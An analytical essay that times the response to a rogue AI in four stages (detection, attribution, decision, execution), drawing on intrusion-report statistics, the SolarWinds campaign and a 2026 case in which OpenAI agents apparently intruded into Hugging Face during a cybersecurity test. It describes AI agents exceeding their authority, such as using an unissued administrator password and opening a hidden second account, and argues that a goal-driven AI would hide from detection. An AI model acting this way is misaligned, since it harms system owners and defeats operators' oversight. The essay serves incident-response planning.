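# Detection, attribution, decision and execution: where the time goes in responding to a rogue AI

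## The four stages and how to time them

A rogue AI is an AI system that takes harmful actions its operators did not authorise, either in pursuit of its own goal or as a by-product of some task. It needs machines to run on, and people own and manage those machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and the power supply. People could in principle withdraw any of these, but they may not be able to do so in time.

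The response lag is the time from the AI's first unauthorised action to an effective cutoff. A cutoff is any measure that removes the AI's means of acting, such as ending its runs, revoking the passwords and keys it uses, disconnecting a network or powering down machines. Before anyone can carry one out, people have to notice that something is wrong, work out what they are dealing with and decide to act. Speeding up a step that is already short saves little time, so it matters which step takes longest. An emergency hotline between governments does not help much if the AI has been at work for months without anyone noticing. If the alarm goes off at once but officials then argue for a week, the delay is in the decision, and better monitoring would do little to shorten it.

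The lag has four stages, each ending with a specific event. Detection runs from the first unauthorised action until someone able to start a response recognises that something is wrong. Attribution follows, and ends when responders know what is acting and whose it is with as much certainty as the people in charge require. During the decision stage, those with authority choose whether and how to act, and the stage ends when they give an order. Execution runs from that order until the AI can no longer act through the systems concerned.

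That last condition is stricter than it looks, because disconnecting a machine does not always end the damage. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2012 and replaced in 2025, warns that some malicious programs respond to a lost connection by overwriting the data on the machine.

Writers on AI emergencies divide the work in similar ways. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) group their recommendations under detection, escalation and containment. Escalation corresponds roughly to the decision stage and containment to execution, while attribution has no heading of its own. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and they warn that containment may fail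 if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Gruetzemacher puts a step he calls verification between detection and response, but he leaves both detection and verification outside his framework. He thinks catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect and verify than lesser ones, but that some could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

### What attribution has to settle

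Attribution covers three questions: whether an AI is responsible, whose it is (which model and which operator), and whether a human is directing it. Responders can carry out a cutoff without answering all three.

To stop an AI at its source, responders have to know whose it is, because only the operator or the company hosting the model can end its runs. Learning that usually also settles whether it is an AI at all. Responders do not need to know whether a person directed it, although the answer matters for blame and for judging whether somebody will start the system again. Officials may still refuse to act until they have that answer, which adds to the lag. A victim that only wants to protect its own network needs none of these three answers, because it can revoke stolen credentials and disconnect machines regardless of who or what is using them.

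NIST took much the same view of ordinary intrusions. In its 2012 guide, it advised incident handlers to concentrate on containment and recovery, since identifying the attacking machine "can be a time-consuming and futile process". That advice suits an organisation that wants to limit its own losses. It applies less well to a rogue AI, which keeps running after one victim has shut it out and may move on to the next, so somebody still has to find the operator.

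In July 2026, days passed between the finding that AI agents had carried out an intrusion and the discovery of whose agents they were. The target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had not determined which model powered the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, which still referred to "attackers" who had used a model. There were no human attackers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which later described their actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve a cybersecurity test.

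### Adding up the stages

When the stages run one after another, the response lag T is their sum:

T = D + A + C + E

D stands for detection, A for attribution, C for the decision (the choice) and E for execution.

Security specialists were adding up response times long before they worried about rogue AI. In 1999 Winn Schwartau proposed time-based security, which compares the time a protection holds, P, with the time needed to detect an attack, D, and to react to it, R. A system is secure if P > D + R. His example is a jeweller's shop. The window offers no real protection, the alarm trips within a second and the police take two minutes to come, so the thieves have 121 seconds. For a computer network he supposes ten seconds for detection, two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to reach the problem and two for the repair, a total of nine minutes and ten seconds. Nearly all of it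 is reaction, the part he thought companies had overlooked. But he assumes a superb detector. Real intruders have often gone undetected for months, a period that intrusion reports call dwell time.

Schwartau's R covers attribution, decision and execution together, but separating them makes it easier to see where a delay occurred. Farhang and Grossklags (2017) begin *When to Invest in Security?* with a hijacking. On 17 February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome told ground control that he had taken over the aircraft and was heading for Geneva. He landed there at 6:02 in the morning without a Swiss escort, because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before eight on weekdays. Farhang and Grossklags count this as a short detection time and an excessive reaction time. The delay was in execution, since the hijacker had announced himself, so attribution took no time, and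 a quicker decision would have been useless with no aircraft on duty.

An invented case shows how to fill in the sum. A company uses an AI agent for overnight maintenance of its servers.

| Time | Event | Stage that ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent starts using an administrator's password that nobody gave it | – | – |
| 02:40 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which nobody reads | – | – |
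| 09:00 | An engineer reads the alert and sees that something is wrong | Detection | 7 h |
| 11:00 | She traces the activity to the company's own agent and finds the run | Attribution | 2 h |
| 11:30 | Her manager orders her to end the run and change the password | Decision | 30 min |
| 11:45 | The run has ended and the old password no longer works | Execution | 15 min |

The lag is 7 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 9.75 hours, and detection makes up 72% of it. If the manager had decided in half the time, the company would have saved 15 minutes. If the alert had woken the engineer and she had grasped the problem by 02:50, the lag would have fallen to 3 hours 35 minutes. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm grows and whether there is a point after which a cutoff can no longer prevent it.

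### Where the sum goes wrong

The formula is only a first approximation, partly because stages can overlap. Suppose the manager hears the engineer's suspicion and at 09:10 orders a halt to every agent on the network. They have all stopped by 09:25, but the engineer keeps tracing the culprit until 11:00. The four durations add up to 9 hours 25 minutes, but the actual lag is 7 hours 25 minutes, because the halt did not wait for attribution. A should therefore include only the time the decision waited for attribution.

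The manager saved those two hours by stopping every uninvolved agent as well. On a larger scale, this approach could do great harm. Gruetzemacher expects that responders who cannot identify an AI's systems may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, which is much of why he worries about collateral damage. Attribution takes time but makes a narrower cutoff possible.

The decision can also be made before an incident starts. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guidance, suggests that organisations let security software contain some kinds of incident automatically. C then shrinks to almost nothing on the day. Other organisations deliberately let an intruder carry on inside a controlled environment to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues call that delay potentially dangerous, since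 the intruder might get into other systems meanwhile. For timing purposes, it should count as a deliberately long decision stage rather than a slow response.

An incomplete cutoff does more damage to the formula. Suppose the agent had opened a second account during the night, and the engineer discovers it only at 16:45. She already knows whose it is, the manager needs five minutes and closing the account takes ten. The AI loses its last means of acting at 17:00, which makes the lag 15 hours, and five of the additional hours are a second round of detection. The sum then needs a term for each round:

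T = (D₁ + A₁ + C₁ + E₁) + (D₂ + A₂ + C₂ + E₂) + …

Each new D starts at the cutoff that failed. This pattern is common enough that NIST included it in its 2012 checklist, where handlers who discover more affected machines return to detection and analysis, then contain again. Nelson and colleagues point out that a superficial search may let an incident continue indefinitely on other targets, unnoticed by the organisation. Responders can also undo a cutoff that worked. Gruetzemacher writes that lifting containment before removing the threat "essentially resets the clock" to where things stood beforehand.

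### Alerts that nobody acts on

In the invented case, a tool raised the alarm after 40 minutes, and a person understood it more than six hours later. By the definition above, detection took seven hours. A vendor of monitoring tools might count only the first 40 minutes and blame the staff for the remaining delay, but an unread alert gives nobody a reason to act, and monitoring software produces a great many alerts that turn out to mean nothing. Nelson and colleagues also separate alerts from incidents. Tools and analysts find potentially adverse events and pass alerts to the staff, and an incident exists for the organisation only once somebody declares that the events meet its criteria.

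The stages are harder to time when somebody does read the alert. If a responder investigates and wrongly concludes that the activity is harmless, nobody has recognised the problem and detection continues. But a responder may instead see that the AI is doing something it should not and judge that it can wait, in which case the time that follows belongs to the decision. In both cases, an outside observer sees an alert followed by a pause and then a cutoff. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026, responders traced the activity to a model evaluation, on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required, and the company cut off the agents' access to the affected service on 5 July. Those roughly eight days count as detection or as decision, depending on what one thinks the responders understood on the first day.

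No definition removes this ambiguity, because it concerns what someone was thinking. To keep it from distorting the totals, each case below records the times of the alert, the recognition and the order to act separately. When the time of recognition is uncertain, it still lies between the alert and the order, and readers who classify that interval differently can recalculate the totals.

### The victim's clock and the operator's clock

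When a rogue AI gets into somebody else's systems, at least two organisations are responding, and they measure different lags. The victim measures from the AI's first action against its systems until the AI can no longer act through them. The operator measures from the first unauthorised action anywhere, which may be much earlier, until the AI can no longer act through the operator's systems. Hugging Face had detected and responded to the intrusion by 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be the intruders.

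The same hours can therefore belong to different stages for the victim and the operator. While the victim is trying to find out whose AI has broken in, it is in the attribution stage, but an operator that has noticed nothing is still in the detection stage. A call from the victim may end the operator's detection stage. Security firms call learning of an intrusion from an outsider external notification. Nelson and colleagues recommend that every organisation have a channel for such reports and take them seriously, including reports that one of its own machines is attacking someone else.

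### Who records the times

NIST's 2012 guide already proposed that response teams log most of what the formula needs: the time from the beginning of an incident to its discovery and to each later stage of handling, and how long the team took to respond to the first report and to inform management. Few public records contain this much detail. Farhang and Grossklags found 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malware in the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of data breaches. Of these, 150 had an exact time to discovery and 59 had an exact time to containment. The only timing information the database requires is the year of the incident. It has no timeline field for attribution or for the decision, so the time spent on them is recorded only as part of the interval between discovery and containment.

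Even that gap is hard to interpret. The database defines both time to discovery and time to containment as starting at the original compromise. Yet one entry from 2015 gives a year to discovery and 15 days to containment, which would mean that the victim contained the breach long before finding it. Whoever filled in the form presumably counted the 15 days from discovery. The entry for Nortel, the telecommunications company, gives four years to discovery and ten to containment. If its compiler followed the definition, Nortel took six years, not ten, to remove the intruders after discovering them.

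## What annual intrusion reports say about detection time

Security companies have better records of detection times than the public databases do, because victims hire them to work out what happened. The longest series comes from Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates intrusions and has published yearly statistics on its cases since 2010 in its M-Trends reports. The series shows how long organisations take to notice human intruders, most of whom work for criminal groups or governments and many of whom are trying to hide. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes attackers who use AI tools for parts of their work, but Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

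### How Mandiant measures dwell time

M-Trends reports the median dwell time, which is the number of days an intruder spends in a network undetected. Dwell time ends at roughly the same point as the detection stage, although Mandiant counts an alert from a security tool as one way for an organisation to discover a compromise.

The latest sample consists of targeted attacks that Mandiant's consultants investigated in 2025. Mandiant gives its size as more than 500,000 hours of work. The report's percentages for dwell time imply at least 412 cases. Technology companies made up 17% of the victims and financial firms 14.6%.

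In 2011, the first year in the series, the median detection time was 416 days. It fell to 243 days in 2012, 229 in 2013 and 205 in 2014. From 2015, the series has separate medians for intrusions that victims found themselves and those they heard about from somebody else.

| Year | All cases (median days) | Found by the victim | Learned from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 |
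| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 |

The median time to detect an intrusion fell from 99 days in 2016 to 14 days in 2025. Victims' share of the discoveries barely changed, from 53% to 52%, so it doesn't explain the drop, but victims did find those intrusions sooner.

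### Who notices first

In Mandiant's data for 2025, victims detected 52% of intrusions themselves, after a median of 9 days. In another 34% of cases, an outside organisation, such as the police or a security company, told the victim, after a median of 25 days (26 in one of Mandiant's charts). In the remaining 14%, the attackers told the victim, usually with a ransom demand, after a median of 7 days.

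The table's increase in external notification time, from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025, is probably an artefact of how the cases were grouped, though Mandiant calls it a significant increase. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gave a 2024 median of 26 days when an outside organisation notified the victim and 5 days when the attacker did. The 11-day figure appears to combine both groups, and the 2025 figure appears to exclude notifications by attackers. On the same basis, external notification took about as long in both years, at 26 and 25 days.

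Attackers who announce themselves pull the overall median dwell time down. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand money to restore them, so they have to contact the victim. In 2025, victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 44% of ransomware cases and 10% of other cases. The median dwell time was 9 days for all ransomware cases and 5 days for those where the attacker gave notice, and no ransomware case lasted more than a year. These short times don't reflect well on defenders, because by the time a ransom note arrives, the attacker has usually done the harm that detection was meant to prevent.

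Ransomware has little effect on the latest median, however. It accounted for only 13% of the 2025 investigations. The share of intrusions discovered within a week was 41.5% overall and 40.5% without the ransomware cases. Interpolating between the published bands suggests that excluding ransomware would lengthen the median by about two days.

Detection time depends much more on whether the intruder wants to stay. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. Several kept their jobs for more than a year before anyone found them out.

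Mandiant offers two explanations for the rise from 11 days to 14. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, attributes it to attackers' growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. The full report points instead to the number of espionage and North Korean cases in the sample. The second explanation fits the figures better. Espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16% of the attacker groups Mandiant encountered, while the medians hardly moved for either the intrusions victims discovered themselves or those they learned of from outsiders. The share of intrusions lasting more than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%.

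### Identifying and containing a breach

Mandiant's measure ends at detection. The usual source for the time after that is IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* report, which IBM has produced with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, for 21 years (IBM, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 2026). The 2026 edition draws on a survey of 602 organisations that had a data security incident between March 2025 and February 2026 (Alston Privacy, 2026). They took an average of 183 days to identify the breach and another 64 to contain it, 247 days in total (SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026). The total rose by 2.5% from the year before, after five years of improvement (Baker Donelson, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026).

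Identification corresponds to the detection stage, and the 64 days cover everything afterwards. Detection's share of the total is then

183 / (183 + 64) = 0.74, or 74%.

The survey does not separate attribution, decision and execution. But detection took almost three times as long as the three combined, so on average it must have been longer than any one of them.

Detection's true share may be higher still, because IBM's definition of containment covers more than shutting the intruder out. Security Today's *India records highest average cost of a data breach* (2025) reports that the total in the previous year's edition included the time to restore services. An organisation can shut an intruder out well before it restores its services. If half of the 64 days went on restoration, detection would make up 85% of the time taken to shut the intruder out.

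IBM's 183 days and Mandiant's 14 are hard to reconcile at first sight. Much of the difference comes from comparing an average with a median. Mandiant sorts its cases by length:

| Dwell time | Share of cases in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A week or less | 41.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 5.6% |
| 1 to 5 years | 5.8% |
| 5 years or more | 0.2% |

If every case lasted only as long as the bottom of its band, the average would still be 45 days, more than three times the median. It would be about 115 days if every case fell in the middle of its band and the longest ones counted as five years. On either assumption, the 6% of cases that lasted over a year account for more than half of all the days intruders spent undetected. The rest of the difference between IBM's and Mandiant's figures presumably comes from their samples. IBM studies only data breaches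 and surveys the organisations that suffered them, while Mandiant's consultants reconstruct many kinds of intrusion.

The 74% also does not describe a typical breach, because a few very long detection times can dominate an average. An organisation that found its intruder after Mandiant's median of 14 days and then took IBM's 64 days to contain the breach would have spent 18% of the time on detection. This calculation is only an illustration, since it mixes two samples, but it shows that the longest step can differ between the average case and the typical one.

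Results for India suggest that AI and automation help organisations detect breaches sooner but not contain them faster. IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026) reports that organisations there that used neither in their security work took 236 days to identify a breach and 75 to contain it. Those with extensive automation took 175 and 81 days, so they identified breaches 61 days sooner but took six days longer to contain them. The comparison does not prove that automation caused the difference, since companies that invest heavily in it may be better run in other ways.

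### How fast the intruders move

Intruders need far less time than defenders do. CrowdStrike, a security company that monitors its customers' systems, measures breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to their move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

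Mandiant's median for ransomware cases is a fairer comparison for these criminals than its overall median, which includes spies. Ransomware intruders went undetected for a median of nine days, about 450 times the average breakout time of 29 minutes. If a protection fails once the intruder reaches a second machine, then by Schwartau's rule the defenders have only those 29 minutes to detect the intruder and react. When detection alone takes nine days, they miss that limit however fast they react.

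Breakout time does not cover every fast attack. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group took the data from online business applications, so it did not need to move to a second machine.

Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and then pass their access to others, who steal data or deploy ransomware. Mandiant measures the time from the first group's earliest activity to the second group's. The median was more than eight hours in 2022 and has since fallen to 22 seconds.

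The 22-second figure covers only the 9% of 2025 investigations that involved this division of labour. In many of them, the first group installed the second group's software as part of the original infection, so the hand-off was automated and nobody in the second group had started working by hand. In one case that Mandiant describes, the hand-off came about 70 minutes after the infection, and the second group did nothing by hand for another 45. Defenders had nearly two hours to remove the infection from a single machine but did not, and the attackers went on to steal terabytes of data, destroy the backups and deploy ransomware.

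Another of Mandiant's clients was still recovering from a ransomware attack when an employee's download let the same access specialists back in. They passed their access to a different group, which moved to other machines and created new accounts. The security team completed every stage of its response and shut the intruders out within two hours of their first access, because the earlier attack had put the staff on alert. But Mandiant notes that the team reacted to the second group's activity and missed the infected download that had let it in.

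### What the samples leave out

Annual intrusion reports count only the intrusions that somebody has found. Suppose ten intrusions begin in the same month, and defenders find four within a week, two after a month, and four never. The median detection time is at most a week for the six known cases, but a month for all ten. If more than half had stayed hidden, the whole group would have no median, because the middle case would never have been detected. Nobody can correct the published figures for hidden intrusions, because nobody knows how many there are.

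Better detection can make the figures look worse, because uncovering an intruder who has been in a network for three years adds a very long case to the data. The growing share of espionage cases in Mandiant's sample could mean that there was more espionage or that defenders caught more of it.

Lost records bias the figures in the other direction. Investigators can date an intrusion only from the earliest surviving evidence, so if the first months of logs are gone, the real dwell time may be longer than the recorded one. The intrusions in which Mandiant found BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that suspected Chinese spies install, lasted an average of 393 days, but many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, and some for 360.

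The companies that publish the figures do not see a random selection of intrusions either. Mandiant's cases come from organisations that decided they needed outside investigators and could pay for them, so its sample probably underrepresents small firms and intrusions that a company's own staff removed quickly. CrowdStrike sees intrusions through software its customers have already installed, so the organisations in its sample are better monitored than most. All three companies also sell products or services for detecting and handling intrusions, and a large gap between attackers and defenders helps them sell. This is no reason to dismiss the numbers, but a company will tend to put the most alarming ones, such as the 22 seconds, in its headlines.

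Some of the groups are so small that a few cases could change the result. Mandiant's published ransomware percentages are consistent with 54 cases, including eight in which an outsider alerted the victim. In the Asia-Pacific region, where the percentages are consistent with 51 cases, the median rose from 6 days in 2024 to 15 in 2025. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it fell from 27 days to 20. A three-day change in the global median is therefore weak evidence that defenders are getting slower. The fall from 416 days to the low teens is much too large for a few cases to explain.

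Dwell time also excludes the time spent deciding on a response and carrying it out. If two organisations each discover an intruder after 14 days, both have a dwell time of 14 days, even if one disconnects the affected machines that afternoon and the other spends three weeks arguing about the cost of the interruption. IBM's containment time would be longer for the second organisation, but it would not show why.

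### What carries over to an AI

An AI that pursues a goal of its own has a reason to hide, because people will stop it once they notice it. It therefore resembles the spies and the North Korean workers more than ransomware gangs, and 122 days is a better guide to how long it would go undetected than the overall median of 14. The spies behind the 2020 SolarWinds campaign also went unnoticed for months. An AI that causes harm as a by-product of a task has no reason to hide and may not cover its tracks. But it will not send a ransom note, so its victims cannot count on the early notice that attackers gave in 14% of Mandiant's cases.

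The North Korean workers did not need to break in, because their employers had given them accounts. A company's AI agents likewise work through accounts the company has given them, often with extensive permissions. IBM found that fewer than half of the organisations in its survey were actively securing such non-human accounts. The agents also give security staff more signals to sort through. CrowdStrike's threat hunters, who search customers' systems for intruders, found that AI agents set off 2.5 times as many leads as people did. CrowdStrike (2026) warns that this makes malicious activity harder to distinguish from the agents' intended work.

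CrowdStrike collects more than 14 million leads a day and sends its customers about 36,000 notifications a year, roughly one for every 140,000 leads. Automated systems do most of the sorting. Mandiant found that organisations that rely on their own staff sometimes let alerts pile up, then close them in bulk without reviewing them properly. An AI's first unauthorised action may well produce an alert and still go unnoticed for weeks.

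Intruders have also benefited from the many devices that nobody watches closely. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the shorter edition for executives, names routers and other network equipment, which often cannot run standard monitoring software and may be missing from the owner's inventory. A large AI model could not run on a router, but it could run elsewhere and use the router to reach the rest of a network, as human intruders do, and the owner would have the same difficulty detecting it.

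The comparison doesn't hold while the AI still runs on its developer's machines. Mandiant's investigators have to reconstruct an intrusion from the traces that the intruder left and the victim kept. A developer can record everything its model reads and writes, including every command it issues, and keep the record for as long as it likes. With a complete record, investigators could date the first unauthorised action to the second, and monitoring software could check every step as it happened. Detection might then take minutes, if the software recognised the action as unauthorised and someone responded to the alert. A company whose network the AI had entered would have no access to that record and would have to rely on its own logs or a call from the developer. If the AI copied itself to machines outside the developer's control, the developer's record wouldn't cover what the copy did there.

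## SolarWinds, 2020: months to detect, hours to order a disconnection

In 2020, spies got into US government networks through software updates for Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. SolarWinds, the company that makes Orion, sent out the updates without knowing that intruders had added code to them. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update. The intruders then broke into fewer than 100 of them, including nine federal agencies.

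The SolarWinds campaign did not involve AI, but the dates of the response to it are unusually well recorded. Detection took months, while the decision to order a disconnection took hours.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Intruders get into SolarWinds' systems |
| October 2019 | They test whether they can add code to Orion |
| 20 February 2020 | They start adding the malicious code |
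| Late March to early June 2020 | Customers can download the tampered updates |
| June 2020 | The intruders remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
| Late November 2020 | FireEye, a security company, finds an intruder in its own network |
| 8 December 2020 | FireEye announces the break-in |
| 12 December 2020 | FireEye tells SolarWinds that Orion is compromised |
| 13 December 2020 | FireEye publishes its findings, and the US cybersecurity agency orders federal agencies to disconnect Orion |
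| 14 December 2020, noon | Deadline for agencies to confirm that they have done so |
| 15 April 2021 | The US government attributes the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR |
| 14 May 2021 | The cybersecurity agency publishes detailed instructions for removing the intruders |

The first date is the least certain. In January 2021, SolarWinds's *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019. Four months later, SolarWinds reported that the intruders had been inside for at least nine months before their October 2019 test, which moves the start back to January 2019 or earlier, but it still did not know exactly when or how they had first got in.

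### How FireEye found the code

FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time, investigates computer break-ins. In late November 2020 it received an alert that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*. Such alerts are common when popular new phones come out, and a busier team might have closed this one. FireEye's staff investigated and learned that the employee had not registered the phone. By then the intruders had spent "several months" in the company's network, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*.

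FireEye knew it had an intruder before it knew how the intruder had got in. At the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Mandia testified that almost 100 people worked on the question and exhausted every other lead before taking apart the Orion software, which he called the last place anyone would look for an intrusion. They turned to Orion because the earliest trace they had was on a server running it. The update contained 18,000 files, and the investigators had more than a million lines of low-level code to read.

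### The length of each stage

For SolarWinds, detection time starts in January 2019, when the intruders entered its systems. For a customer they reached through Orion, it starts no earlier than late March 2020, when the first tampered update came out. The table uses the last day of each of those months as the start date, which gives the shortest detection time consistent with the record. Detection ends on 12 December 2020, by which time FireEye had confirmed that the intruders got in through Orion, and execution includes only the disconnection of Orion.

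| Stage | Customers' clock | Share | SolarWinds' clock | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 256 days | 99.0% | 681 days | 99.6% |
| Attribution | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Decision | 2 days at most | 0.8% | 2 days at most | 0.3% |
| Execution | 12 hours | 0.2% | 12 hours | 0.1% |
| Total | 258.5 days | | 683.5 days | |

By either measure, detection took far longer than Mandiant's median of 24 days for 2020 or its more recent median of 122 days for espionage.

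Attribution counts as zero because the decision did not wait for it. The two days for the decision are an upper limit, because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, may have learned about the Orion compromise only when FireEye published its findings on 13 December. CISA issued its order that same night, just before midnight according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

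The 12 hours for execution is a deadline, not a measured time. A CISA official told GAO that most agencies with affected versions completed the required steps, but did not say how many met the noon deadline. Even if the last agency took a week longer, detection would still make up 96% of the customers' total time.

The figures would change more if detection were counted as ending when FireEye recognised an intruder, about 17 days before it confirmed the code in Orion. Detection would then have lasted about 239 days, or 92% of the customers' total. That is the right way to count for FireEye, which could certainly have started a response in its own network at that point. But the other victims still had no idea that anyone was in their networks, and nobody could have told them where to look.

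### A cutoff without a culprit

The US government named the SVR 123 days after CISA gave its order. If CISA had waited for that announcement and nothing else had changed, the customers' lag would have grown from 258.5 days to 381.5.

CISA did not need to know who the intruders were to issue *ED 21-01*, its emergency directive of 13 December. The directive originally referred only to "malicious actors", and CISA added the attribution to the page the following April. CISA said it was acting because a product widely used on major federal networks was being exploited, the potential for further compromise was high, and a successful compromise would have a grave impact. It knew which versions of Orion to suspect and could give agencies the fingerprint of a malicious file to search for. The only remedy it knew of was to disconnect the software.

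The law also helped, because it lets CISA's director issue an emergency directive in response to a threat that is "known or reasonably suspected" and requires civilian agencies to comply. CISA therefore did not have to negotiate with each agency, although it had no such power over military and intelligence networks.

Responders suspected Russia early. Just before Thanksgiving (26 November), Mandia went to see the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, about the break-in at his company. He felt "very early on" that it was a Russian foreign intelligence operation, according to Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021). So at least one part of the government had heard about the intrusion more than two weeks before the order. But nobody could work out what to switch off just from knowing the likely culprit. The order came within two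 days of FireEye finding the code in Orion. Suspecting a foreign state may have made officials take the threat more seriously, but it cannot have been enough by itself to prompt the order.

People became certain of the culprit at very different times. At the Senate hearing in February 2021, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that substantial evidence pointed to Russian foreign intelligence and none pointed anywhere else. George Kurtz, the head of CrowdStrike, could not corroborate the Russian link but had no reason to doubt it. FireEye's analysts had given the intruders a provisional label. They merged it with APT29, a name for a known SVR group, only in May 2022, according to a note added to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). Formal attribution mattered for punishing Russia, and on the day it was announced,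 the president signed an order blocking property over harmful Russian activities, including cyberattacks. A mistaken sanction against a foreign state is much harder to reverse than a mistaken order to disconnect a monitoring program.

CISA's order turned out to be too broad. It covered every Orion version within a range, and five days later CISA narrowed the list to five that contained the malicious code. Meanwhile, agencies had lost a tool they used to monitor their own networks. That loss was tolerable, and CISA later let them run a clean version under certain conditions. The same reasoning would justify quickly cutting off a rogue AI if responders knew which program or accounts it was using and could do without them for a few days.

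### Signs that nobody put together

Several organisations noticed something suspicious before FireEye did. According to SecurityWeek, the security firm Volexity investigated a break-in at a think tank in June and July 2020 and deduced that the infection had probably come from the think tank's SolarWinds server, but could not fully explain how. In August, staff at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, apparently scanned the malicious file. It is unclear what, if anything, they did about it, according to the journalist's website Krebs on Security (2021).

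SolarWinds has acknowledged two customer incidents that it now thinks may be related to the attack. It investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause. The second came in November 2020, and SolarWinds again missed the malicious code.

When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, sued SolarWinds in 2023 over its statements to investors, it alleged that the company had signs of a compromise as early as May 2020. That month, a government agency warned the company that its software might be compromised, according to ProgramBusiness' *SEC Sues SolarWinds Over 2020 Hack Attributed to Russians*, a news report on an insurance trade site. In June, while investigating an attack on a customer, the company's head of security wrote that it was "very concerning" that the attacker might have been looking to use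 Orion in larger attacks, according to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown*. In October, a customer asked whether SolarWinds had seen activity like the attack the customer had just suffered. An employee said it had not, then told a colleague that he had "lied", according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2023). The SEC dropped the case in 2025, so no trial tested these allegations.

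If the October exchange happened as alleged, one victim plainly failed to learn about another. The other signs are harder to judge, because they look much clearer in hindsight. Pooling them would not have revealed the code, since SolarWinds and two security companies had already looked for it together without success, and FireEye needed thousands of hours to find it. But it might have persuaded somebody to spend those hours. Few organisations would take a supplier's software apart over one unexplained break-in, but three that all led back to the same product would make a much better case for doing so. If Volexity's suspicion had led to the code by the end of July, detection on the customers' clock would have taken 122 days instead of 256.

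Poor information sharing therefore probably caused some of the delay, but not all of it. These signs date from 2020, when the intruders had already been inside SolarWinds for about a year, and customers had no evidence to share until the attacks reached them.

Victims had reasons to keep quiet. Mandia listed the fear of class actions, a falling share price and bad publicity, and argued for a confidential channel like the one pilots and air traffic controllers use to report safety problems. Smith told the senators that information about attacks is held in silos, within the government as well as in companies. GAO also heard that sharing was slow, partly because agencies classified information at different levels. Those complaints concerned the response after December, so they help explain why the clean-up took so long but explain little of the delay in detection.

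### Disconnecting Orion and removing the intruders

Disconnecting Orion closed one way in, but by then the intruders had obtained passwords and keys that let them log in as ordinary employees, and these still worked after the software was off. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy also triggered a feature in the malicious code that stopped it from running, but Mandia acknowledged that this did not remove intruders from networks they had already entered. On 6 January 2021, CISA reported evidence that the intruders had other ways in, and it was investigating cases where it had found no compromised copy of Orion.

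At the agencies the spies had actually entered, execution therefore took far longer than the 12 hours in the table. Several agencies still had steps to complete in June 2021. Even if they had all finished on June 1, removal would have taken 170 days from the order. The customers' total would then be 428 days, 60% of it detection and 40% execution. Some of the 170 days went to finding accounts and footholds that nobody had known about, which is a second round of detection, but the public record does not separate the searching from the removal.

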